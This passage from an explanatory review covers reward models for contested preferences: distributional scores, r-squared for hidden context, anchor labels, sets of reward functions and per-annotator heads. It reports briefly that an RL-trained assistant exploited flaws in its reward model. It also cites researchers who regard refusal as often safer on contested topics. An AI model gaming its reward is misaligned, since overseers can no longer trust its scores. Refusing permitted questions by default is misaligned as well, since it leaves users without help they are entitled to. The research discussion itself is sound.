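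Fang and colleagues also used their MultiPref reward models to train a small assistant, and judged its answers with a larger reward model. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, soft and majority labels performed about equally well. During reinforcement learning, the assistant trained with majority labels soon got worse as it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, while the one trained with soft labels held up better. This makes sense because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the margins.

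The judge also gave each answer a single score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant preserved minority views. Its settings make that unlikely, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of only 0.02. At that weight, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the more popular answer by more than 20,000, even if the judge's scores had the correct margin for a 55-to-45 vote.

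## Reward models that predict a range of scores

When annotators disagree about which of two answers on assisted dying is better, a reward model that gives each answer one score can only move the two scores closer together. A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores. A divisive answer can then have a wider range than one everyone finds acceptable, even if their averages are equal.

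Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which describes how the answer's value varies with that context, for example from one annotator to the next. The range doesn't describe uncertainty from limited data, so it shouldn't shrink to a single score however many comparisons developers collect.

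### Bell curves and categories

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Together they define a bell curve of possible scores. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

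Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It does the job that the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry model. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, the formula gives 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 59% when both are 3. The loss for a recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the predicted chance:

loss = −ln Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

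The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the model outputs a probability for each. Its loss counts a tie between the two scores as half a win:

loss = −ln [ P(chosen answer's score is higher) + ½ P(scores are equal) ]

This version can predict that an answer will probably score either very well or very badly, with little chance of a score in between. A bell curve can't represent this because it has only one peak.

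Both versions draw the two scores independently. This describes opinions on assisted dying poorly, because someone who values the yes-leaning answer highly will usually value the no-leaning one less. In the earlier example with two equal camps and a clumsy copy of the yes-leaning answer, single scores missed all three vote shares by 14 points. The categorical version can still match them exactly, by giving the no-leaning answer an equal chance of the top or bottom score and placing the other two answers in the middle.

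The result makes the no-leaning answer look divisive and the yes-leaning answers look uncontroversial, even though the camps disagree equally about both. If the clumsy copy had been of the no-leaning answer, the yes-leaning answer would have received the wide range instead. If the data contained a clumsy copy of each, no set of bell curves could match every vote share.

### Measuring hidden context with r-squared

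To summarise how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers adapt r², a statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

An r² near 1 means that most of the variation in value comes from differences between answers, which the model receives as input. The researchers attribute the remainder, 1 − r², to hidden context.

They first tried the method on their toy problem, in which hidden context matters only for alternatives numbered 0.8 or above. The fitted models correctly gave those alternatives wide ranges. Calculated from the true values, r² for this problem is 0.34, so hidden context accounts for about two-thirds of the variation even though it affects only a fifth of the alternatives.

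### The test on mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real text using Anthropic's comparisons, in which workers were asked to choose the more helpful reply in some cases and the less harmful one in others. At first the combined data contained little hidden context, because the two kinds of comparison came from different kinds of conversation and a reward model could infer the worker's instruction from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original worker, the two agreed 63% of the time.

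They then trained models based on Llama-2-7B and calculated r²:

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so it reflected the mixing of objectives. The absolute values are harder to interpret because r² differs by up to 0.26 between the two versions on the same data. One likely reason is that the categorical version's training included a small bonus for spreading probability over several scores, which lowers r².

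The researchers also tested whether the ranges could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, and counted how often each model scored the unsafe answer higher. To check ordinary usefulness, they measured how often each model agreed with workers about which of two replies was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
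|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the score that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals μ − 2.33s. Unsafe answers often had high means because they did what the user asked, but they also had wide ranges because the harmlessness labels counted against them. Ranking by the low quantile penalises the wide range.

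All of the improvement came from ranking answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. With the mean, both distributional models ranked the unsafe answer higher more often than the standard model did. With the low quantile, the categorical model ranked it higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model ranked it higher in 38 pairs, a much less convincing difference in a sample of this size.

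The experiment shows that a distributional model can find a conflict between two objectives without being told which objective produced which label. But the researchers had built this conflict into much of the data, and it came from the labelling instructions, so a single worker who followed each instruction in turn could have produced both sets of labels without any disagreement about values. Every pair in the test also had a right answer, which was the one the low quantile tends to favour. On assisted dying, some people object to each answer, so a preference for caution doesn't settle which is better.

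### Using the strength of preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional models on real disagreement between annotators. They kept the bell curves but changed the training in two ways.

First, they used the strength of each preference. If the scores drawn for two answers differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts that the annotator will call a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 corresponds to a slight preference and a larger one to a significant preference. Training then brings the predicted shares of these labels close to the shares that annotators actually gave. Suppose two answers have equal means, so that any vote between them should be even. The labels still depend on the combined spread, √(s(A)² + s(B)²):

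| Combined spread | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

Graded labels can distinguish a pair of answers that everyone finds equally good from a pair that sharply divides people, if annotators mean roughly the same thing by "slightly" and "significantly".

Second, the researchers let the two scores be correlated during training, since people tend to judge similar answers similarly. They set the correlation to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned factor. This correlation can't be negative, so the method still can't represent camps that rate one answer high because they rate the other low.

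To flag a divided pair, they subtracted a multiple of the two spreads from the gap between the two means. A low result suggests that annotators are divided. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict what share of annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags answers that are likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen pair with strong preferences on both sides as more divided than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

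| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| One predicted score, every rating | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded and correlated | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
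| Classifier of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models detected division better than the single-score models and were about as accurate at picking the preferred answer. The earlier method's accuracy on MultiPref was close to guessing, so its weak detection may partly be because the model had learned little. The HelpSteer2 column offers a more useful comparison, because the classifier and the model with one predicted score learned from the same ratings. Only the classifier detected division better than chance. Predicting the whole distribution therefore seems to help detection, although the two models also used different rules for flagging pairs.

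Even the best result, 0.648, is weak. About 150 of every 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs had strong preferences on both sides. If the detection scores of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a developer would have to flag about 325 pairs to catch half of those 150, and 250 of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. About 23% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random.

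*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between the variance that models predicted from an item's text and the actual variance of people's ratings. Items with strongly opposed ratings may matter most, but they were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed the ratings would be. The study suggests using such predictions to decide where to buy more annotations, which can save money even when the predictions are weak.

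### One probability for two unknowns

There is a more basic objection to learning a spread from choices alone. Two answers have two means and two spreads. Suppose we fix the origin and the scale by giving the no-leaning answer on assisted dying a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The yes-leaning answer's mean and spread are still unknown, and the data supplies only one number to determine them, the vote share of 55%. Many combinations fit it perfectly, including these:

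| Yes-leaning answer's mean | Its spread | Predicted vote share | Its low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1 | 55% | −2.15 |
| 1.26 | 10 | 55% | −22.0 |

The choice between them can change which answer a system selects, even on identical data. The no-leaning answer's low quantile is −2.33, so a system that ranks by low quantiles would choose the yes-leaning answer in the first case and the no-leaning answer in the second.

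More answers per prompt would help. Comparing five answers in every possible pair gives ten vote shares for eight unknowns, which can be enough if the bell curves are independent. But MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two answers per prompt. A reward model trained on choices between two answers can learn each answer's spread only by generalising from other prompts, and if it generalises badly, the votes on a single pair can't correct it.

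Psychologists have long known about the problem, because the bell-curve model dates from Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, describes how they fix some quantities by convention. One scheme sets the variances of the first and last items to 1 and assumes that the last item is independent of the others. These conventions let researchers calculate the remaining quantities, but a variance that a researcher has set to 1 contains no information about how divided people are. Researchers can also ask people to choose among three answers at a time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that such choices determine the means, variances and correlations of bell-curve scores, once the origin and scale are fixed.

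No number of comparisons can determine the origin or scale of the scores. Fang and colleagues prove that every predicted vote share stays the same when a constant is added to all the means, or when all the means and spreads are multiplied by the same positive number. A spread of 3 is therefore neither large nor small in itself.

Neither change affects r², because adding a constant doesn't alter the variance of the means and rescaling multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. But this is partly because r² measures less than it appears to. For a single pair, it equals k² / (k² + 2), where k is the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. The vote share alone determines k, so r² is 0.008 in both rows of the table above and can't show whether a close vote came from indifference or from two firm camps. The fall in r² on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data may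 therefore reflect little more than labels that had become harder to predict, which would also have shrunk an ordinary model's margins.

A second weakness appears when developers calculate r² over answers to many prompts. As with ordinary reward scores, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt, which changes the variance of the means and therefore r².

### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues propose to fix the origin and scale with extra labels. Besides comparing answers, an annotator would say whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the two bars, the share of annotators who place an answer above bar k is:

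q_k = Φ( (μ − τ_k) / s )

Two shares give two equations for the two unknowns. Writing z_k for the value at which Φ(z_k) = q_k, the solution is:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

In this example, the low bar is at −1 and the high bar is at 1. If 95% of annotators place a bland answer above the low bar and 5% place it above the high bar, its mean is 0 and its spread is 0.6. If 60% place a divisive answer above the low bar and 40% place it above the high bar, its mean is also 0, but its spread is 3.9. The two answers might tie in a direct vote, but comparing each one with the bars distinguishes them.

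In their experiments on preference data, however, the researchers derived the anchor labels from machine scores rather than from a population of annotators. They had either a separate Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models, acting as a judge, score each answer, then set the bars at a low and a high quantile of those scores. Each answer therefore got one machine verdict instead of a share of people's verdicts. The proof shows that anchors reveal the spread of people's values when the labels come from those people. With one machine verdict per answer, the learned spread partly reflects how hard that verdict is to predict from the text.

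The anchors did improve the reward models. These are some of the accuracies on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% |
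| Mean and variance, DeepSeek Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, predicting a spread did not consistently help, and the spread was so strongly correlated with the mean that it added little information beyond it. Anchors weakened that correlation. The models kept most of their advantage with only half of the anchor labels.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better spreads. Anchor labels from a capable judge also teach the reward model that judge's standards, which could raise accuracy on a benchmark with designated right answers. On PPE-P, which uses people's preferences, the MultiPref model with DeepSeek Flash anchors was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model with soft labels (58.2% against 59.3%). These scores don't measure whether the spread is wider for pairs that annotators disagreed on.

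### Ratings and free-form distributions

Other designs don't assume a bell curve, so a model can represent two opposing groups as two peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model rate each answer from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits as the score distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's rating is strictly higher than the rejected one's.

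The paper presents two-peaked ratings as a way to capture disagreement between annotators, but two peaks in a model trained with this loss aren't evidence that annotators fall into two camps. The loss treats a tie as a failure, so the best fit to any split vote has no ties. A model can fit a split vote without ties only if at least one answer has a gap in the middle of its ratings and another answer's ratings fall inside that gap. The same shape would therefore fit annotators who found two answers equally good and picked at random.

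The paper also adds quality labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", and trains the model to concentrate its ratings in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 to match. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on a quality-rating test from 81.0% to 90.9% and halved the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But a single label pushes the ratings for a contested answer towards one range, which discourages a second peak. The main experiments measure accuracy and calibration, and don't compare the predicted distributions with how annotators split.

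Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model uses a technique from image generation. It starts from a random number and removes noise in ten steps, guided by the prompt and answer, to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

The researchers compared these distributions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which range from 0 to 4. People's helpfulness ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. On average, the model's distribution was 0.80 points away from the annotators', measured by how far ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. A baseline that gave every answer the overall distribution of ratings was 1.03 points away. For correctness, the model was again closer on this measure (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline was slightly better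 on two other measures.

The model also produced several peaks more often when people disagreed:

| Spread of people's helpfulness ratings | Model outputs with several peaks |
|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

This is evidence that the shape carries information about disagreement, but the signal is noisy. Together with the 43% figure, these rates imply that almost half of the outputs with several peaks belong to answers on which annotators were at most one point apart. The pattern for correctness was nearly identical (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%). People don't usually disagree about correctness because they hold different values, so several peaks can't be read as a sign of a contested question.

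### Should an assistant avoid divisive answers?

Developers can use the spread to choose answers that few people object to. Fang and colleagues found that when they picked the best of several answers, ranking them by lower quantiles selected answers that a larger reward model scored higher. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model, with a mild penalty of 0.4 standard deviations, improved by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points in similar tests. Both tests measured the quality of the chosen answers, but not whether they were fair to people who disagree.

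On a contested question, the answer that a low quantile favors depends on which answers are available. Suppose each side of the assisted dying debate values its own answer at 1 and the opposing answer at −1, and everyone values a refusal at −0.5 and a balanced answer at 0.4.

| Answer | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-leaning | 1 | −1 | 0.10 | −1 |
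| No-leaning | −1 | 1 | −0.10 | −1 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.5 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Ranking answers by a low quantile of their scores favours the balanced answer, which seems right, but ranking by the average does too. If no balanced answer is among the candidates, the low quantile favours the refusal, which has the lowest average score. With a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations, the yes-leaning answer would still rank above the refusal, but with a penalty above about 0.6 it would not. *RVPO* (2026), which penalises disagreement between objectives instead of annotators, found that performance on medical questions rose and fell unpredictably as the size of the penalty changed.

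Penalising spread protects a minority that an answer would hurt, but works against a minority that an answer would help. In Shirali and colleagues' example, 10% of people find an answer offensive, and using the low quantile rules it out. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has an average value of 1.2 but a standard deviation of 4.4. Even the mild penalty lowers its score to −0.56, below an answer worth 0 to everyone. The low-income students value the information so much more than the others do that the spread is large, and the penalty for that spread leaves them without it.

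Ranking by the lowest 1% also lets any group larger than that block an answer for any reason. An accurate answer about vaccines could lose to a vague one because 3% of annotators believe something false. *RVPO* makes a similar point about its own penalty, which does not depend on the meaning of what it enforces and could be used with biased reward models as well as good ones.

Some researchers limit risk without minimising it. *DARC* (2026) selects among finished answers under a constraint on risk, using proxies for annotator disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) defines risk as the chance of doing worse than a reference model, and notes that alternatives such as worst-case regret may capture different aspects of reliability. Its method also needs reasonably accurate estimates of variance, which choices between two answers don't provide. Even with a better estimate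 of the spread, deciding how much weight to give the unhappiest annotators would still require a judgement about fairness.

All these rules still turn the range back into a single ranking. Chua and colleagues warn that even methods designed with diversity in mind can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers also read the answers with wide ranges themselves to look for problems before release. A developer could also have the assistant present several positions whenever the range is wide. But with today's detectors, most of the questions this would affect would not strongly divide people, and many of the rest would divide them over length or layout.

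## Sets of reward functions matched to the vote shares

A distributional reward model gives each answer a separate range of scores, so it doesn't record that the people who like one answer are the people who dislike another. Suppose annotators compare the yes-leaning, no-leaning and balanced answers on assisted dying. As before, 55% of annotators are in the yes-leaning camp, and each camp values its own answer at 1, the balanced answer at 0.4 and the opposing answer at −1.

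A categorical model could give the yes-leaning answer a 55% chance of scoring 1 and a 45% chance of scoring −1, with the reverse for the no-leaning answer. If it draws the scores independently and counts ties as half, it matches all three vote shares exactly. But it describes a different population:

| Which one-sided answers a person likes | Actual annotators | Independent ranges |
|---|---|---|
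| Only the yes-leaning answer | 55% | 30% |
| Only the no-leaning answer | 45% | 20% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |
| Neither, so the balanced answer comes first | 0% | 25% |

A developer who trusted the right-hand column would think that a quarter of people shown both one-sided answers would like neither, when everyone would like at least one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* points out that a model with independent scores also can't use a person's known preferences to predict their other preferences.

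A reward function that scores every answer from one point of view keeps these judgements together. In this example, two functions are enough. One, with a weight of 55%, ranks the answers yes-leaning, balanced, no-leaning, and the other, with a weight of 45%, ranks them in reverse. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues learn such sets of functions from vote shares alone. They avoid sorting annotators into demographic groups, partly because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

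### Pairwise calibration

Each function in the set votes for whichever answer it scores higher, however small the margin. The set's predicted vote share is the total weight of the functions that vote for the first answer:

p̂(A over B) = Σ over j of α_j × [1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0]

Here r_j is a reward function and α_j is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If p is the share of annotators who prefer A, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when:

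average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

The average covers many prompts, with pairs of answers written by the starting model. Since ε is a squared error, a value of 0.01 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

Micha gives an example in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a talk on the work. Two of three annotators prefer A to B, the third prefers B to A, and all three put C last. A single reward function has to rank either A or B above the other. Two functions with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 match the vote, and both put C last, so the set also preserves the ranking all three annotators agree on.

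Sets of reward functions can match some vote shares that independent bell curves can't. Four functions exactly match the vote shares in an earlier example, which had two equal camps and a clumsy copy of each side's answer. Each camp has one function that scores the originals above the copies, with a weight of 45%, and one that does the reverse, with a weight of 5%.

### How many functions are needed

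For one prompt with m answers, a set of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions can always match the vote shares exactly. For 10 answers, that is at most 46 functions. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a set that matches exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Some combinations of vote shares can't come from any population of people with consistent preferences. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true in any one ranking, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%, which rules out shares of 70% each. An efficient way to find perfectly matched sets would also detect every such impossibility, and so would solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards.

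An approximate match needs few functions. If we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough for a mean squared error of at most ε across pairs.

The arithmetic is the same as for the standard error of a vote share, with functions in place of votes, and the result doesn't depend on the number of annotators, prompts or answers. Eight functions are always enough to keep the typical miss to at most 18 points. A particular population may need far fewer, as the two camps do. But the proof uses annotators' complete reward functions, which nobody observes, so it shows that a small set exists but not how to find it.

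### Removing outliers

A set can match the votes and still contain a function whose views almost nobody shares. To identify such functions, Halpern and colleagues measure how often each one disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its rate exceeds:

β × (lowest possible rate) + (β + 1) × √ε

The developer chooses β, which must be at least 2. Outliers then hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them adds at most that much to the set's typical miss. Suppose β is 11, the best possible function disagrees with annotators 5% of the time, and the set typically misses by 1 percentage point. The outliers are then the functions that disagree with annotators more than 67% of the time. They hold at most 10% of the weight, and the set without them typically misses by at most 11 percentage points.

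The guarantee weakens as people disagree more. In MultiPref, the more popular answer gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with annotators 37% of the time. The lowest threshold the theorem allows is then 74%, but even a function that always preferred the less popular answer would disagree only 63% of the time, so no function could count as an outlier.

This definition also measures unpopularity, which isn't the same as being extreme or harmful. If the same 20% of annotators were outvoted on every pair, their function would disagree with a random annotator 80% of the time. With β at 3 and a perfectly calibrated set, the threshold would be 60%, so pruning would remove the minority's function. A group that differs only on a few contested questions is less likely to be pruned, because its function agrees with most people about the rest.

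### Fitting one function at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set in stages. They train a first reward model on soft labels by minimising the squared gap between σ(margin) and the vote share. They then count only which answer it prefers and calculate the error that remains on each pair:

residual = vote share − share predicted by the set so far

They train a second reward model, from the same starting point as the first, to bring σ(margin) close to this residual. They then add it to the set and choose all the weights again to minimise the total error, without changing the functions. Each further round adds another function in the same way.

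If the first function prefers the yes-leaning answer on assisted dying, it predicts a share of 100%, and the residual is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. Since σ can't be negative, the second function gets closest to this by strongly preferring the no-leaning answer. Weighting the two functions 0.55 and 0.45 then matches the vote.

The formula works less well on pairs that the set already predicts correctly. If everyone prefers A to B and the first function does too, the residual is 0, which pushes the second function to prefer whichever response the data lists second. If the order is random, these effects cancel out, so the second function learns little from pairs on which everyone agrees. The second function corrects the first one's errors, and may not represent a point of view that anyone holds.

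### Tests on four datasets

The researchers fitted sets of eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets. They compared these sets with the best possible deterministic model, which always predicts that 100% of annotators will make the majority's choice. On new prompts, sets of only two to four functions often had a lower squared error than this model. The gains levelled off at about six functions.

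The deterministic model sounds like a demanding baseline, but it has to be completely confident about every pair. If the majority's share is p, its squared error is (1 − p)². A rule that ignores the text and always predicts 50% has an error of (p − 0.5)². The difference is 0.75 − p, so the uninformed rule wins whenever the majority's share averages less than 75%:

| Dataset | Who voted | Average majority share | Baseline's error minus that of always predicting 50% |
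|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | people | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | ten reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | people | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the baseline on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 therefore doesn't show that a set has learned anything about which pairs divide people. The result for TL;DR is more impressive, although that dataset has only 3,217 pairs.

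A fairer baseline would be a single ordinary reward model trained on soft labels, with σ(margin) as its predicted vote share. When a prompt has only two answers, as in HelpSteer2, such a model can in principle match any vote share exactly. A set has a built-in advantage only when a prompt has at least three answers and no single score per answer can reproduce the vote shares between them. The first model in each set is already trained to predict vote shares, but the test counts only which answer it scores higher. The preprint doesn't report how closely that model's predicted probabilities match the votes.

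Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) come closer to this comparison in *MiCRo*. They fit a weighted mixture of Bradley-Terry models to ordinary choices, without annotators' identities, and let the weights vary with the prompt. They prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an unavoidable error when the population contains groups with different preferences. But a mixture without information about an annotator's group can have the same error. If two equal groups firmly disagree about a pair, both kinds of model predict 50%, and both have a loss of 0.69 per vote.

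Shen and colleagues report that their mixture beats other methods on benchmarks with several criteria, but much of the conflict in their training data was between criteria. For HelpSteer2, they made separate labels from the ratings of each quality, such as helpfulness, and mixed the labels. Neither study shows that several reward functions predict annotators' vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels.

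Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the functions in a set differ from one another. Each function ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings varied considerably between functions, though least for TL;DR. But functions that had fitted noise would also produce different rankings. The paper's hand-picked examples suggest that many differences concern style. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five functions all chose cautious, neutral responses that varied in length, tone and emphasis.

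### Three ways to use a set

Developers can train a separate assistant on each function. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the results.

One option is to show several views. The system sends the question to every assistant and either lists their answers or merges them into a single consensus statement. On assisted dying, a user would see the case for each side.

Another option is to let the user choose by matching a stated preference to one of the assistants, which requires a way to find the right match. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, tested a related idea on simulated tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm. They extracted a few main directions of preference from anonymous choices, asked each new user to make some comparisons, and gave more weight to the directions that predicted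 that user's choices. Their method predicted users' preferences more accurately than an earlier one that needs annotators' identities, but they didn't test it on chatbots. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. The 2025 paper gives this risk as one reason to keep sets small.

The remaining option is sampling, which sends each request to one assistant chosen at random according to the weights. On assisted dying, about 55% of users would get the yes-leaning answer and 45% the no-leaning one. This preserves the split across the population, but each user sees only one randomly chosen side. The researchers consider sampling especially valuable for creative work, where variety is useful in itself.

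The proportions also depend on how each assistant is trained, because pairwise calibration assumes that each assistant always gives the answer its reward function scores higher. If the penalty for drifting from a neutral starting model has a weight of 1 and each function scores one answer 1 point above the other, each assistant gives its higher-scoring answer only 73% of the time, and the overall split is 52 to 48.

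Halpern and colleagues doubt that pairwise calibration is always appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues. They don't want an assistant to express its own opinion or mirror the population's, and they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. But they add that frequent refusals make an assistant less useful and that seemingly neutral answers can frame an issue in a biased way. Their doubt applies most clearly to sampling. Showing several views is closer to the neutral answer they recommend, and a developer could also use the set only to estimate how divided people are.

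### Why the functions need not match real groups

It is tempting to read a function with a weight of 45% as the voice of 45% of the population. But different sets can match the same votes, as these two do for the three answers on assisted dying:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Weight in one set | Weight in another |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-leaning, balanced, no-leaning | 55% | 10% |
| No-leaning, balanced, yes-leaning | 45% | – |
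| Yes-leaning, no-leaning, balanced | – | 45% |
| Balanced, no-leaning, yes-leaning | – | 45% |

In both sets, the yes-leaning answer gets 55% of the vote against each of the others, and the balanced answer gets 55% against the no-leaning one. The left-hand set describes the actual camps. In the right-hand set, nobody puts the no-leaning answer first, and 45% put the balanced answer first. A developer who relied on the right-hand set might leave the no-leaning answer off a list meant to represent everyone.

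Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of reward functions can match the same votes, and they aim only to find one that does. More votes of the same kind wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. Saravanan and colleagues prove a related limit on what can be learned about disagreement from anonymous choices.

The same ambiguity affects how a function combines views on different questions. Suppose annotators also split 55 to 45 in favour of keeping zoos, and the same 55 people are in the majority both times. Anonymous votes don't show this overlap. A set could match both votes while giving 45% of its weight to functions that favour the yes-leaning answer but oppose zoos, and only 10% to functions that favour both. A user who chose an assistant for its position on assisted dying could then get one with a position on zoos that nobody on their side holds. To learn which views go together,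 developers need to know which votes came from the same person.

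## Models of individual annotators and of stated context

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a small change to take account of who voted. An annotator-level model receives an identifier for the annotator, i, as an extra input, and gives each answer a score for that person:

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, i) − r(B, i))

An annotator's identifier can be an arbitrary number. It stands for whatever is stable in that person's judgements, including values, tastes and habits, so the model receives this part of the hidden context as an input. The model can then score the yes-leaning answer on assisted dying higher for one annotator than for another, and can learn whether people who favour that answer also want to keep zoos. Context that changes for the same person, such as the month in which someone asks for gardening advice, stays hidden.

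### Ten predictions with the same average

Suppose a model predicts how ten annotators would vote on a pair of answers. In one case it gives five of them a 95% chance of preferring the first answer and the other five a 5% chance. In another case it gives all ten a 50% chance. The average is 50% both times, and a pooled model would give both pairs a margin of zero. The individual predictions separate them, because the variance of a random vote has two parts:

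p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the predictions + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

Here p_i is the prediction for annotator i and p̄ is the average prediction.

| | Five at 95%, five at 5% | Ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between people | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Average doubt about each person | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share due to differences between people | 81% | 0% |

The last row can serve as a measure of how contested a question is, but a low value is ambiguous. Ten predictions of 50% might mean that these people would waver, which asking each of them twice would reveal, or that the model has too little information about them. If the two firm camps exist but the model can identify a person's camp correctly only 60% of the time, its predictions become 59% and 41%, and the share falls from 81% to 3%. A model that has memorised chance votes makes the share too high. A high value also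 shows only that people differ in a lasting way, and that difference could be about style, such as the use of bullet points.

### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave each annotator a separate output layer, called a head, on top of one shared language model. Their model classified texts, but a reward model could use the same design to output a score for each annotator.

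Their main dataset has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators checked for hate speech. About three of them labelled each post, and each annotator labelled about 4,800 posts on average. The trained heads predict how each of the 18 would label any post. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20.5 for an ordinary classifier and 158 for 18 separate models. The majority vote of the heads also matched the annotators' majority slightly better than a classifier trained on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3 on F1, an accuracy measure suited to rare labels).

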